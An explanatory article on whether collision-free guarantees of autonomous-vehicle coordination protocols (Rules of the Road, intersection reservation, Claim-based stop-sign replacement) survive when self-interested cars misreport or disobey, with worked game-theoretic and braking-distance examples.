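# Safety guarantees of multi-agent coordination protocols when agents are self-interested

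## What is a coordination protocol, and what does it promise?

A coordination protocol is a set of rules that tells each agent what to report, when to yield and which actions it may take. An agent is anything that decides for itself how to act, such as a car, an aircraft, a warehouse robot or a program on a network. Protocols let agents share a road, a runway or a block of computer memory without a central controller. Many protocols have a mathematical proof that nothing will collide, and most of those proofs assume that every agent follows the rules.

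The smallest useful case is two driverless cars approaching a crossing with no traffic lights. Car A comes from the south, car B from the west, and their paths meet in the middle. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) defines coordination as decision making that orchestrates vehicles' actions towards a goal that no vehicle could reach, or reach as well, alone. Either car could cross an empty junction without help, but with both approaching, they need an order in which to cross.

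In one protocol for deciding which car goes first, each car records the time at which it passes a mark fifty metres before the crossing and sends that time by radio. The car with the earlier time gets the turn. If the times are equal, the turn goes to the car on the other's right, which is A. A car without the turn must drive slowly enough that it can still stop before the crossing. The turn passes on only when the car holding it has left the crossing.

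### Safety and liveness

People want this protocol to ensure that the cars never hit each other and that both get across. The first is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. The second is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977) introduced these terms, which computer scientists still use, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

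A crash happens at a definite moment, so a recording up to that moment is enough to show that safety has failed. A liveness failure can't be shown this way, because even after B has waited at the line for an hour, it might still cross in the next minute.

Safety alone is easy to guarantee, since cars that never move never collide, but such cars are useless. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) notes that the safety theorem for its autonomous-car protocol would still be true if all agents stopped for all time, so it also proves a liveness theorem. More generally, any correctness property, meaning any statement that is true or false of a single run of a system, is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". Lamport recalls this result, by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024).

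Deadlock is a typical way for a protocol to lose liveness while staying safe. Agents wait for one another and none can move. If four cars reach the crossing at once, one on each arm, and the rule is "give way to the right", each has a car on its right, so all four wait. Liveness also sets no time limit, since it promises only that each car will cross eventually. For this reason Mariani and colleagues list quality separately, measured at a junction by delay or queue length. They also allow a bounded probability in place of "never" in the safety promise, and a time limit in place of "eventually" in the liveness promise.

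Proofs that something never happens under a protocol usually rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Checking the start and each kind of step is enough to show that the condition always holds, whatever order the steps occur in. Testing every possible run is infeasible, because agents acting at their own pace can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways.

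For the two cars, a condition that works is that at most one car holds the turn, only that car may be in the crossing, and every car without the turn can still stop before the crossing. It holds at the start, when both cars are far enough back to stop. No permitted step breaks it afterwards, because B may accelerate only as far as the speed rule allows, A enters only with the turn, and the turn passes to the other car only when the crossing is empty. The simpler condition "at most one car is in the crossing" is not enough. If A is in the crossing and B is two metres short of it at 50 km/h, that condition holds, but a moment later it fails and B has had no chance to prevent it. The manoeuvre that B keeps in reserve, usually full braking, is its backup plan.

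With several agents, such a proof must also show that no agent's step breaks a condition another agent relies on. For example, car A must never use up the room car B needs to brake. The proof covers only the steps in the agents' programs, so if B's owner rewrites B's program, the proof still holds for the original programs but doesn't cover the new one.

### What the guarantee assumes

A safety guarantee therefore has the form "if these assumptions hold, this never happens". Cai and colleagues write theirs as P ⇒ □Q, where P means that every car begins with a safe backup plan, □ means "at every moment from now on", and Q means that no two cars occupy the same spot.

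The assumptions behind the guarantee for A and B fall into three groups:

- Physical: the brakes stop the car within the distance that the model predicts, the road is not icy, and both cars start far enough back.
- Communication: the radio messages arrive, in time and unaltered.
- Behavioural: each car sends its true arrival time, and the car without the turn really does wait.

*Rules of the Road* is a good example because it lists its assumptions by number. Most are physical or concern the road: cars move according to the stated dynamics, fixed obstacles stay off the drivable squares, and traffic lights work. Another rules out errors in the messages cars use to signal their intentions and settle conflicts. The most important behavioural assumption, that all agents select their actions according to the protocol, is in the opening clause of the theorem instead of the list. The assumption about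 communication errors does not cover it, because a perfect radio link can transmit a false arrival time as accurately as a true one. A false statement like this about preferences, intentions or physical state is a misreport.

Behavioural assumptions also deserve separate treatment because incentives can affect whether they hold. An engineer can measure how often brakes fail, and that rate does not depend on who would profit from the failure. But whether B's owner lets the car wait its turn may depend a great deal on how much the owner loses by waiting. The protocol determines that loss, so changing the rules can change how far people follow them.

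### Obedient, self-interested and malicious agents

The standard classification comes from work on computer networks with many owners. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides the participants in a shared service into altruistic, rational and Byzantine. The plainer names obedient, self-interested and malicious fit the crossing better.

An obedient agent follows the protocol even when doing so is against its own interest. If B is obedient, it waits for A even when its passenger is about to miss a train. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) prefer "obedient" to "altruistic" because such agents do what the designer asked and need not care about anyone's welfare. Their example is users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent who keep uploading after their own download has finished because the software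 does so by default.

A self-interested agent departs from the protocol when it expects to gain. If nobody checks arrival times, a self-interested B reports a time two seconds too early and takes A's turn. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that an agent stays with the protocol when it would gain nothing by departing, because departing takes some effort.

A malicious agent may do anything, including harm itself to harm others. A malicious B might park in the middle of the crossing or ram A. The category also includes broken cars, such as one that sends false times because its clock is wrong. A designer who must prepare for every possible behaviour doesn't need to know whether the behaviour is deliberate.

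Self-interested agents such as A and B both want to avoid a crash, but they still compete because each would rather go first. The car that stops loses time and uses energy getting back up to speed. A courier firm may want priority for an urgent parcel. A taxi company whose cars reach the kerb half a minute sooner may win passengers from a rival, and over a whole fleet this could increase its market share. Mariani and colleagues accordingly class intersections as a competitive problem among self-interested vehicles. They class merging on to a motorway in normal traffic as closer to cooperation, because everyone there has a common interest in not crashing. The line looks blurry, since drivers at a junction share that interest, but the two cases differ in how much a driver gains by going first.

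### The two cars as a game

Game theory provides terms for describing when an agent would gain by departing from a protocol. Kesselheim and Heuser (2023) set the crossing as a student exercise in *Algorithmic Game Theory*. Two drivers reach a junction, each can stop or cross, and a driver who stops loses a little time. The table below uses invented numbers and lists driver A's result before driver B's in each cell.

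| | B crosses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A crosses** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **A waits** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. A's utility is 0 if it crosses at once, −1 if it has to wait and −100 if it crashes. The number should include everything the owner cares about. Aiyer and colleagues count power consumption and the threat of fines among the costs, so introducing a new fine creates a different game.

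A *best response* is a strategy that gives an agent the highest utility, given what it believes the others will do. If A believes that B will cross, its best response is to wait, because −1 is better than −100. If A believes that B will wait, its best response is to cross.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In symbols, uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for every agent i and every alternative strategy τᵢ, where σ is the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ is everyone's but i's. The table has two equilibria in which neither car acts at random: A crosses while B waits, or B crosses while A waits. As Abraham and colleagues stress, an equilibrium is only guaranteed to be stable, so it can be a bad outcome for everyone in it.

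The protocol proposes that each car report its time truthfully and then drive in order. These strategies are not an equilibrium of the whole protocol, although the driving part is one on its own. If A has the turn and uses it, B's best response is to wait, so this part needs no enforcement. But if A passed its mark first and reports the truth by radio, B gets −1 by being honest and 0 by claiming an earlier time.

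A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports into an allocation, and sometimes payments. At the crossing, the mechanism allocates the first turn. Suppose that A's passenger would lose 3 euros' worth of time by waiting and B's passenger 1 euro's worth, and that a roadside computer requests these figures from both cars and gives the first turn to the car that reports the higher one.

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Giving the turn free to the agent that claims to value it most is not strategyproof, because B can claim 50 euros and win. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, shows that charging the winner its own bid fails too, since A would then bid less than its true value of 3 euros, closer to B's bid. The economist William Vickrey's rule, under which the highest bidder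 wins and pays the second-highest bid, is strategyproof. If both agents bid honestly, A goes first, pays 1 euro and gains 2 euros. If B instead claims 50 euros, it pays 3 euros for a turn worth 1 euro to it. If A bids less than 1 euro, it loses the turn and the 2-euro gain.

Strategyproofness covers only what the cars report. B may report truthfully to the computer and still drive on when it is told to wait.

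### Social laws

A drives into the crossing at its turn without slowing down, which is safe only because B's program keeps B out. Inspecting A alone would not show that it is safe. The idea that safety can be a property of the group, produced by rules imposed on all agents in advance, goes back to *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995). The paper credits the underlying image to earlier work by Yoram Moses and Tennenholtz.

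Their starting point was a plan to fill a building at Stanford with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not write all the code and foresee every encounter. But if nobody constrained the robots beforehand, they would have to negotiate or appeal to a controller at every step. A social law is a compromise that sets some rules in advance and leaves the rest to each programmer. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating. Each programmer gives up some freedom and can rely on everyone else having given up the same.

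The hard part is deciding how much freedom to take away. Shoham and Tennenholtz, who study robots on a grid with n rows and n columns, observe that forbidding all motion would prevent collisions but also keep the robots from reaching their goals. Their simplest law sends all robots round a single loop through every square. This prevents collisions and gets every robot to its goal, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent square. A subtler law lays one-way streets over the grid and lets robots through junctions in order of arrival, with ties going to those moving along columns. This junction rule is very nearly the one that A and B use. If the robots are few for the size of the grid and can sense their neighbours, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps under this law.

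Both results hold, in the paper's words, "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, examined that condition and noted that when each agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. He called a law stable if, roughly, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do while the other agent obeys. His agents judge each option by its worst outcome. "B waits while A crosses" is stable because the worst outcome of breaking it is a crash. "B waits a full minute after A has gone" is not stable, because B can go sooner without risking a crash with A. Safety engineers often want that kind of extra margin, but it is also what a self-interested car has most reason to trim. Tennenholtz proved that some encounters have no stable social law.

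Designers have often overlooked the problem of self-interested participants. Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker (2007) write in *Distributed Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that computer science has traditionally assumed that a central planner dictates the algorithms and that most machines obey, while a few are broken or subverted. Shneidman and Parkes complained in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* that much work on file-sharing and similar networks ignored users' ability to alter the software for selfish reasons. Competing car companies could alter their cars' software in the same way, and they have the engineers and a motive to do so.

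Suppose a protocol is proven to prevent all collisions if its physical and communication assumptions hold and every agent obeys it. Now suppose those assumptions still hold, but each agent is self-interested and departs from the protocol, in what it reports or does, whenever it expects to gain. Does the protocol still prevent all collisions? When it doesn't, which departures only delay the others, which cause crashes, and what changes to the rules, payoffs, vehicles or enforcement would restore the guarantee?

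## How do protocols for cooperating vehicles rule out collisions?

Understanding how a safety guarantee works when every car obeys the protocol makes it easier to see where the guarantee depends on obedience. Cai and colleagues prove such a guarantee for cars that follow one another and change lanes, but leave junctions to traffic lights. Reservation protocols replace the lights by having each car book the part of the junction it needs before driving in. Later work has extended both approaches.

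### Precedence by position

*Rules of the Road* models roads as grids of squares and time as a series of steps. Each car starts a step on one square, then picks an acceleration and a manoeuvre: driving straight on, turning left or right, or changing lanes.

Every car moves once per step, but the cars choose their moves in an order that depends on their positions. Among cars travelling the same way along the same road, the one further ahead chooses first, whichever lane it is in. Cars that are level choose at the same time. Cars on different roads, or on opposite sides of one road, have no order between them. Each car works out this order only for the cars around it, but the local orders can't contradict one another, because that would require a cycle of cars on one stretch of road in which each car is ahead of the next.

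To choose a safe move, a car must know the positions, speeds and intentions of all cars in a region around it, which the paper calls its bubble. Cars outside the bubble are too far away to interfere with that move or with an emergency stop immediately after it.

### Ranked rules

A car first decides what it would like to do by checking each possible action against ten yes-or-no rules. *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design* (Cai, 2021) sets out these rules in plain words. Three concern collisions with moving cars, with fixed obstacles, and during left turns across oncoming traffic. Four concern traffic law, such as stopping at red lights and not blocking a junction. The other three concern progress towards the destination.

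The rules are ranked in tiers, with safety and traffic law above progress. To compare two actions, the car sets aside rules of equal rank that both actions satisfy, then chooses the action that satisfies the highest-ranked remaining rule. It therefore chooses stopping at a red light over driving through it, however much time driving through would save.

Cai builds such rankings into assume-guarantee profiles. A car's profile is a pair of sets (A, G), where A contains all the rankings that the car assumes other cars may follow, and G contains the one ranking that it promises to follow. The promise binds the car only while the others follow rankings in A. In Cai's example, A contains every ranking that puts safety first and includes lawfulness somewhere. A group of cars is compatible if the ranking each car promises to follow is among those that every other car assumes (Gⱼ ⊆ Aᵢ for every two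 different cars i and j). A car's action is blameworthy if it breaks the car's own guarantee, thereby falsifies another car's assumption, and has a bad result.

Compatible cars can still crash. In an example from Cai, car Y finds debris in its lane and can either wait or pull into the oncoming lane to pass. Car X, coming the other way, can hold its speed or accelerate. Both rank avoiding a collision first. In one Nash equilibrium, X holds its speed while Y passes, which is better for Y. In the other, X accelerates while Y waits, which is better for X. If each car acts on the equilibrium it prefers, X accelerates, Y pulls out and they collide. The cars therefore need a rule for deciding who gives way, in addition to their ranked rules.

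### Conflict requests and tokens

On an open road, the question of who gives way arises mostly with lane changes, because the car behind in the new lane may need to slow down. When a car picks its intended action, it ignores the rule against collisions with moving cars. Otherwise, it would never propose a lane change that required another car to yield. The protocol restores the rule before the car acts.

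Suppose car C, in the left lane, intends to move right, and car D is slightly behind it in the right lane. If their intended actions clash, C sends D a conflict request. C may send one only to a car in its bubble that has the same heading and is level with or behind it. C may not send one if D, even after braking as hard as it can, would be too close to stop safely behind C. A flag marks that situation, and C must then drop the lane change for this step.

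The cars settle the conflict by comparing token counts. Each car's count rises by one in every step in which it makes no progress and returns to zero when it does. The car with the highest count among those exchanging requests wins, and identity numbers break ties. If C wins, D must brake fully, and C may change lanes if the move also passes the collision check. If D wins, C stays in its lane. A car that has waited longer is therefore more likely to win. However, each car reports its own count, so a car that overstated it would win more often.

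### The safety proof

A car's backup plan, here full braking in a straight line, is safe if the car would hit nothing and break no traffic rule while carrying it out. The proof uses three statements about a time step t:

- Pₜ: at the start of the step, every car has a safe backup plan.
- Iₜ: every action that a car takes in the step avoids a collision and leaves all cars, its own driver's and everyone else's, with safe backup plans.
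- Qₜ: no two cars occupy the same square during the step.

Cai and colleagues assume that the cars start with safe backup plans (P₀). They then show that if the cars have safe backup plans at the start of a step (Pₜ), they take only safe actions during that step (Iₜ). Safe actions prevent collisions in that step (Qₜ) and ensure that the cars have safe backup plans at the start of the next (Pₜ₊₁). By induction, no step contains a collision.

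The last two implications follow almost directly from how the paper defines Iₜ. The work lies in Pₜ ⇒ Iₜ, which says that cars following the protocol choose only safe actions if they all begin with a safe backup plan. The proof considers where the other cars may be:

- Cars ahead have already chosen their moves, so a car can check its own move against theirs. It always has at least one move that passes the check, because it can brake.
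- Cars behind have kept enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes fully. Driving straight on or braking can't endanger them. A lane change could, and the flag rules out the dangerous ones.
- Level cars choose at the same moment, so a check against their moves is unreliable. The token rule allows at most one winner in each conflict, and the losers give way.
- Cars on crossing roads have a red light and stop. A car turning left across oncoming traffic waits until its light has turned red and the oncoming lanes are clear.

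An example shows how the first two cases fit together. In the paper's simulations, top speed is three squares per step and a car can change its speed by at most one per step. In this example, car F travels at speed 3 behind car E, which travels at speed 1, with three empty squares between them. If both brake, E stops where it is, while F covers two more squares, then one, and then stops, so three empty squares are just enough.

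Now E moves forward one square. If F kept its speed, it would end the step with one empty square ahead but would need three to stop. The protocol forbids this move because F's backup plan would no longer be safe, even though F would not have hit anything yet. F must slow to 2, which leaves two empty squares when it needs only one to stop. If E had braked instead, F would have one empty square left, which is still enough.

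The proof assumes that cars obey the protocol in specific ways, such that the car behind has kept its distance, the loser of a conflict brakes, and crossing traffic stops at red. As Cai points out, the theorem also requires all cars to have the same limits on speed and acceleration. These limits can take any value, but the theorem does not cover a road shared by lorries and sports cars.

### The liveness theorem and the simulations

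The safety theorem holds in any traffic, but the liveness theorem, that every car eventually reaches its destination, holds only when traffic is sparse. In denser traffic, cars can fill every square of the loop of road around a city block, and if each is waiting for the car in front, none can move.

The condition is N < M − 1, where N is the number of cars in the whole network and M is the number of squares in its smallest loop, not counting squares inside junctions. If that loop has 40 squares, the theorem covers at most 38 cars. Adding more blocks of the same size doesn't raise the limit, because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which all the cars end up in one loop. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative.

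With so few cars, every loop has a gap. The car behind the gap moves into it, leaving a gap for the next car, so every car in the loop eventually moves. Elsewhere the proof works backwards from the exits: the car nearest an exit can leave, which frees the car behind it, and so on. Tokens prevent a car from waiting forever to change lanes. Cars that have just moved have a token count of zero, so a car that keeps waiting eventually has the highest count. The proof holds only if red lights last long enough for waiting cars to change lanes and no car changes its route on the way.

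Simulations covered three maps: a straight road, a small grid of city blocks and a large one. Each map had 100 runs of 250 steps, with more cars than the liveness theorem allows. No cars collided and no deadlock occurred. On average, 77% of cars reached their destinations on the straight road, 36% on the small grid and 43% on the large one.

These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of delay because new cars could appear at any step, and some of those still driving at the end had only just set out. The absence of deadlock suggests that the density condition is stricter than necessary, although 250 steps is a short time to look for deadlock. Every simulated car obeyed the protocol, so the runs tested whether the program matched the proof of safety, but not what happens when a car disobeys.

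### Booking space at a junction

*Rules of the Road* requires traffic lights at every junction, so it would not help cars A and B at their crossing. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) replaces the lights with an intersection manager, a computer that takes bookings from cars.

An approaching car sends a Request with its arrival time, arrival speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them, first with the car accelerating as hard as it can and then, if that fails, at constant speed. If both simulations would put the car on a tile at a moment when another car has booked it, the manager sends a Reject. Otherwise it books the tiles and sends a Confirm, which also tells the car how to accelerate on the way through. The manager handles requests first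 come, first served. Two cars can be in the junction together as long as they never need the same tile at the same time, which saves time compared with traffic lights.

Real cars arrive slightly early or late, so the manager also books each tile for a short time before and after the car needs it. A small fixed margin covers sideways errors. Tiles at the edge of the junction need more time because a car turning right leaves slowly, and a faster car leaving by the same lane just after it might be unable to brake.

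Dresner and Stone's design aim is that cars following the protocol should never collide in the junction, barring gross malfunctions and extraordinary events. They say no stronger guarantee is possible, because a suicidal driver can always steer into oncoming traffic. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they do not prove a safety theorem.

The design still has a two-part invariant. No two cars have the same tile booked for the same time, and every car in the junction has a booking and keeps to it. The manager can maintain the first part by itself because it keeps the only list of bookings, but only the cars can maintain the second.

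Lost messages delay cars but don't cause collisions, because a car that receives no reply has no booking and stays out of the junction. It was harder to ensure liveness, meaning that every car eventually gets through. In an early version, cars could not accelerate inside the junction, so they crossed more and more slowly until traffic came to a standstill. Cars further back in a queue also booked space that the car at the front needed.

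Dresner and Stone note that the manager can't solve this by refusing a booking to every car behind one without a booking, because cars don't report their positions and could lie if they did. Instead it estimates a car's distance as vₐ(tₐ − t), the arrival speed multiplied by the time left until arrival. After refusing one car, it refuses any car in the same lane that seems to be further away, until a nearer car gets a booking. The estimate relies on reported speeds and times, which Dresner and Stone think cars have no incentive to misstate.

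These protocols also accommodate human drivers, who can't send requests. These drivers follow ordinary traffic lights, and the manager treats every path with a green or yellow light as though a human-driven car might be anywhere on it. Automated cars with a booking may cross on red if they stay clear of those paths.

### Booking without a manager

A computer at every small junction would be expensive, so *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a protocol in which cars settle the order among themselves by radio. They use only two types of message. A car sends a Claim to announce that it intends to use the junction, and a Cancel to withdraw its earlier Claims. A Claim gives the car's identification number, lane, planned turn, arrival time and exit time, and whether it is standing at the junction. It also includes a message number so that other cars can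 discard old Claims. Cars start listening as they approach and start sending 75 metres from the junction.

Two Claims conflict if the paths cross and the times overlap. A car that has stopped at the junction beats one that is still moving. Otherwise these rules decide which Claim has priority:

1. Between moving cars, the one with the earlier exit time goes first.
2. Between stopped cars, the one on the right goes first.
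3. If neither is on the right, a car going straight on goes before one that is turning.
4. If the order is still open, the lower identification number goes first.

The last rule also breaks the four-car deadlock that "give way to the right" produces on its own. A Claim that wins under these rules dominates the other. The protocol then requires five things of every car:

1. It may not enter while another current Claim dominates its own.
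2. It may not enter until it has broadcast its Claim for at least 0.4 seconds.
3. It must leave the junction by the exit time in its latest Claim.
4. It must keep to its lane inside the junction.
5. It may claim to be stopped only if it is standing at the junction.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues aim for a protocol that results in no collisions if all vehicles follow it correctly. Like the intersection manager, the protocol has no formal proof, but the reasoning is short. Both cars apply the same rules to the same two Claims, so they agree on which one dominates. The car with the weaker Claim stays out, and once the other car is inside, no new Claim can dominate that car's. The 0.4 seconds give the cars time to receive each other's messages, and are twenty times the longest radio delay the design assumes, 20 milliseconds.

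In this protocol, a car that hears no Claims assumes the junction is free, whereas a car that relies on an intersection manager stays out if it hears nothing. If enough Claims were lost, two cars could therefore both conclude that they may enter. The authors expect occasional losses to be harmless because cars repeat their Claims constantly, but leave tests of radio failure to future work.

The simulations measured delay at a four-way junction with one lane in each direction. Under the Claim protocol, most cars crossed without slowing down when traffic was below 0.3 cars per second. A four-way stop delayed each car by about 3 seconds even when the junction was empty, and traffic lights by about 18. The protocol could handle roughly 0.7 cars per second, twice as many as the four-way stop.

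The paper assumes that drivers are self-interested and will take any legal action to cross sooner. It argues that a car has little reason to lie about its path or exit time, since it would risk being hit, but concedes that a car could benefit from falsely claiming to have stopped.

### Extensions up to 2026

In a June 2023 journal version, Cai and colleagues recast their protocol as a behavioural contract, which also makes it possible to assign blame. The two guarantees are unchanged, and both still require every agent to comply. The original paper named pedestrians, cyclists, imperfect sensors and dense traffic as open problems.

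*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses mixed traffic, in which automated cars from different makers share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Each automated car plans its own path and sends the plan to a roadside computer. The computer checks about three seconds ahead for collisions, stop-signal violations, deadlock and stalling, and overrides only the unsafe plans.

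Their motivating example resembles the crossing of A and B. Two cars have conflicting plans at a junction without signals. A separate safety system in each car prevents a crash, but the cars then wait for each other because neither system has a way to determine which car should yield. The roadside unit can send one car ahead and slow the other down.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with seven automated driving systems and found 87.80% fewer safety violations on average. The setting was much more realistic than a grid of squares, but the result does not prove that collisions never happen. The design aims to preserve an invariant, the absence of the four hazards, provided that the unit perceives and predicts traffic accurately and the cars follow their assigned paths closely.

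The system also depends on the cars' cooperation. Once the unit has matched a report to a car it can see, it uses the position and plan that the car sent instead of its own prediction. Its commands work only if the car carries them out. The industry standard SAE J3216 distinguishes four classes of cooperative driving: sharing status, sharing intentions, seeking agreement, and prescriptive cooperation, in which an authorised body directs a car's actions. *COSAFE* belongs to the prescriptive class, which the standard defines as one where the car complies.

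Cai and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty on a 2021 poster about their contract: "Other agents can act to intentionally make safety impossible." The table below separates assumptions of that kind from the rest. The entries for *Rules of the Road* are conditions of the theorems, and those for the two reservation protocols are assumptions the safety argument depends on.

| Protocol | Assumption | Promise about behaviour? |
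|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Road | Every car starts on its own square with a safe backup plan | No |
| Rules of the Road | All cars have the same dynamics | No |
| Rules of the Road | Every junction has working traffic lights, and every car knows their state | No |
| Rules of the Road | Requests, token counts and intentions arrive without error | No |
| Rules of the Road | Cars give their true token counts and intentions | **Yes** |
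| Rules of the Road | Cars act by the protocol, including stopping at red and braking after losing a conflict | **Yes** |
| Rules of the Road, liveness only | N < M − 1, roads have at most two lanes each way, and red lights last long enough but not for ever | No |
| Rules of the Road, liveness only | Cars keep to their planned routes | **Yes** |
| Intersection manager | Timing and steering errors stay within the margins | No |
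| Intersection manager | Digital signatures expose corrupted messages | No |
| Intersection manager | Cars give their true size, speed, arrival time and braking ability | **Yes** |
| Intersection manager | Cars enter only with a booking and keep to its terms | **Yes** |
| Claim protocol | Cars within range hear one another's Claims in time | No |
| Claim protocol | All cars agree on which paths cross | No |
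| Claim protocol | Digital signatures prevent a car from using another's identity | No |
| Claim protocol | Claims are true, including the statement that a car has stopped | **Yes** |
| Claim protocol | Cars with a dominated Claim stay out, and cars inside keep their lane and leave on time | **Yes** |

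## Which departures from the protocol pay, and which cause collisions?

Agents can depart from these protocols in three ways. An agent can misreport a preference, such as how urgently it needs to go first. It can misreport a physical fact or an intention, such as its speed or a planned turn. Or it can report truthfully and then not do what it agreed to do. For each kind of departure, it matters whether the agent benefits and whether a collision can result.

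### Exaggerating to win priority

Car B exaggerated its preference by claiming that a turn worth 1 euro to it was worth 50. If A believes B and waits, the lie changes who goes first but endangers nobody, because both orders are equally safe.

The token counts in *Rules of the Road* have much the same role. A count records how long a car has gone without making progress, but the protocol uses it only to decide who wins a conflict. Cai and colleagues don't analyse false counts, but their rules are precise enough to work out what would happen.

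Suppose car D reports 1,000 tokens in every conflict. It wins every conflict with an honest car, so it gains by lying. Even after winning, it must check before changing lanes that it wouldn't hit anyone and that the car behind could stop. Neither check uses token counts, so if D follows the rest of the protocol, its lie delays other cars without endangering them.

Lying breaks the liveness proof, which requires that a car that keeps waiting eventually wins. Suppose car C has waited 12 steps to change lanes before its turn-off. If every car that comes alongside claims to have waited 1,000 steps, C loses every time, and the cars queuing behind it wait too. A single liar would soon drive past, but every self-interested car has the same reason to lie. If they all report the same maximum, identity numbers settle every conflict, and a car whose number loses these ties may never change lanes.

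The safety proof requires each conflict to have at most one winner, so it holds only if D tells everyone the same false number. If D told C that it had no tokens but still acted as the winner, both cars would act as if they had won, and C could change lanes into a square that D was driving into. A self-interested D has no reason to do this, since it would be in the crash, but a malicious or faulty car might.

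### Hiding an intention

Falsifying intention signals is more dangerous because other cars use them to predict where the sender will be. Suppose C and D are side by side in neighbouring lanes. D signals that it will drive straight on, then moves into C's lane. C detects no conflict from the signals, so it drives on and the two cars collide.

The collision check can't prevent this because it is unreliable between cars that are level with each other. The proof relies on tokens to settle any clash between such cars, but if D's signal is false, C never learns of the clash.

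This lie therefore undermines the safety proof, but it rarely benefits D, because D would be in the collision too. D might still gain if it expected C to leave room anyway, for example because C had signalled that it was about to brake. D could then change lanes without a contest that it might have lost, but C's signal may also be false.

### The false "stopped" Claim

In the Claim protocol, a moving car may gain by falsely reporting that it has stopped at the junction, because a stopped car's Claim beats a moving car's. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues concede this and suggest spot checks. A "stopped" Claim beats even the Claims of moving cars whose paths don't cross the sender's, so one lie can hold up everyone approaching the junction.

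A car that reports a false exit time could still be inside when the next car enters. Falsely reporting "stopped" seems to carry no such risk, but whether it is safe depends on how late the car does it. The paper doesn't work this out, though its rules and a few assumed speeds are enough for a rough answer.

Suppose A is driving straight at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and has a valid Claim. B wants to turn left across A's path. Because turning is slow, B would leave the junction after A, so an honest B would have to give way. Instead, B claims to have stopped. It must broadcast this Claim for 0.4 seconds before entering, while A travels 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 metres.

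To stop, A needs v²/2b metres, where v is its speed and b its braking rate, plus the distance it covers before the message arrives. *Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner, 2009) gives a braking rate of 10 m/s² for a van in its simulator. If A is such a van, it needs 9.8 metres to brake, and a radio delay of 20 milliseconds adds 0.3 metres, for a total of 10.1 metres.

| A's distance from the junction when B starts to lie | What A can do | Result |
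|---|---|---|
| More than 10.1 m | Stop before the junction | A loses its turn |
| 5.6 to 10.1 m | Neither stop in time nor enter before B may | Possible collision |
| Less than 5.6 m | Enter before B may | Safe only if B then waits for A |

If B lies when A is 75 metres away, A only loses time. The dangerous stretch is 4.5 metres long, and A crosses it in about a third of a second. With weaker brakes, say 7 m/s², A would need 14.3 metres to stop and the stretch would be nearly twice as long. In general, a late lie can leave A unable to stop in time whenever v/2b plus the radio delay exceeds the broadcast time. For the van, this can happen at any speed above about 27 km/h. At 50 km/h, a broadcast time of 0.72 seconds would eliminate the dangerous stretch.

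Suppose A is 9 metres away when B, rolling at 7 m/s, starts to lie. B is allowed to enter after 0.4 seconds. If A keeps going, it reaches the junction after 0.64 seconds, while B is turning across its lane. If A brakes, it stops about a metre inside the junction. The protocol forbids A to enter but has no rule for a car that loses its turn when it is too close to stop.

An honest car could also send a late Claim by stopping at the line just before A arrives, but it would then have to start from rest. At 3 m/s², it would take about 1.4 seconds to cover its first three metres, and A would probably be through by then if A had kept going. B is more dangerous because it is already moving when it reports that it has stopped.

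The last row of the table is also unsettled. In the longer workshop version by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, no Claim can dominate that of a car already inside the junction. But no rule makes the inside car's Claim dominate a "stopped" one, so read literally, the rules let B enter while A is still crossing. Dresner later closed this gap by giving the car inside higher priority. He also lengthened the broadcast to 0.5 seconds and let a "stopped" Claim beat only Claims that conflict with it. The revised protocol was partly meant to give cars fewer opportunities to gain from false Claims. But "stopped" still beats "moving", so a moving car still gains by claiming to be stopped, and B could still catch the van between 7.0 and 10.1 metres from the junction.

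A careful self-interested B would lie early, while A can still brake, because B would be in any crash too. A's Claim includes an arrival time, so B can tell when A is close. But the Claim doesn't include how well A can brake, so B may misjudge how much warning A needs. Lost messages would shorten that warning further. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested message loss with honest cars and found no failures when fewer than 40% of messages were lost. At losses of 40% to 60%, five of 1,200 half-hour simulations contained collisions.

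### Not doing what was agreed

The most direct departure is to drive on after losing a conflict. This can cause a collision, but it seldom benefits the offender when the other car is using its turn, because the offender is likely to crash. Agents have a stronger incentive to trim a safety margin.

Car F in the earlier braking example should slow from 3 squares per step to 2. If it keeps its speed instead, it ends up one empty square behind car E. If E then accelerates, F can brake and regain a safe distance one step later, but if E brakes, F can't avoid hitting it.

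Suppose F gains 0.1 by trimming the gap, on the scale where a crash is a loss of 100. Trimming then benefits F on average whenever the chance that E brakes at that moment is below about 1 in 1,000. If cars did this a million times at half that risk, they would cause about 500 collisions, even though each car was right to expect a gain. So self-interested agents can cause crashes even when a crash is bad for everyone in it, because a small risk of one can be worth taking.

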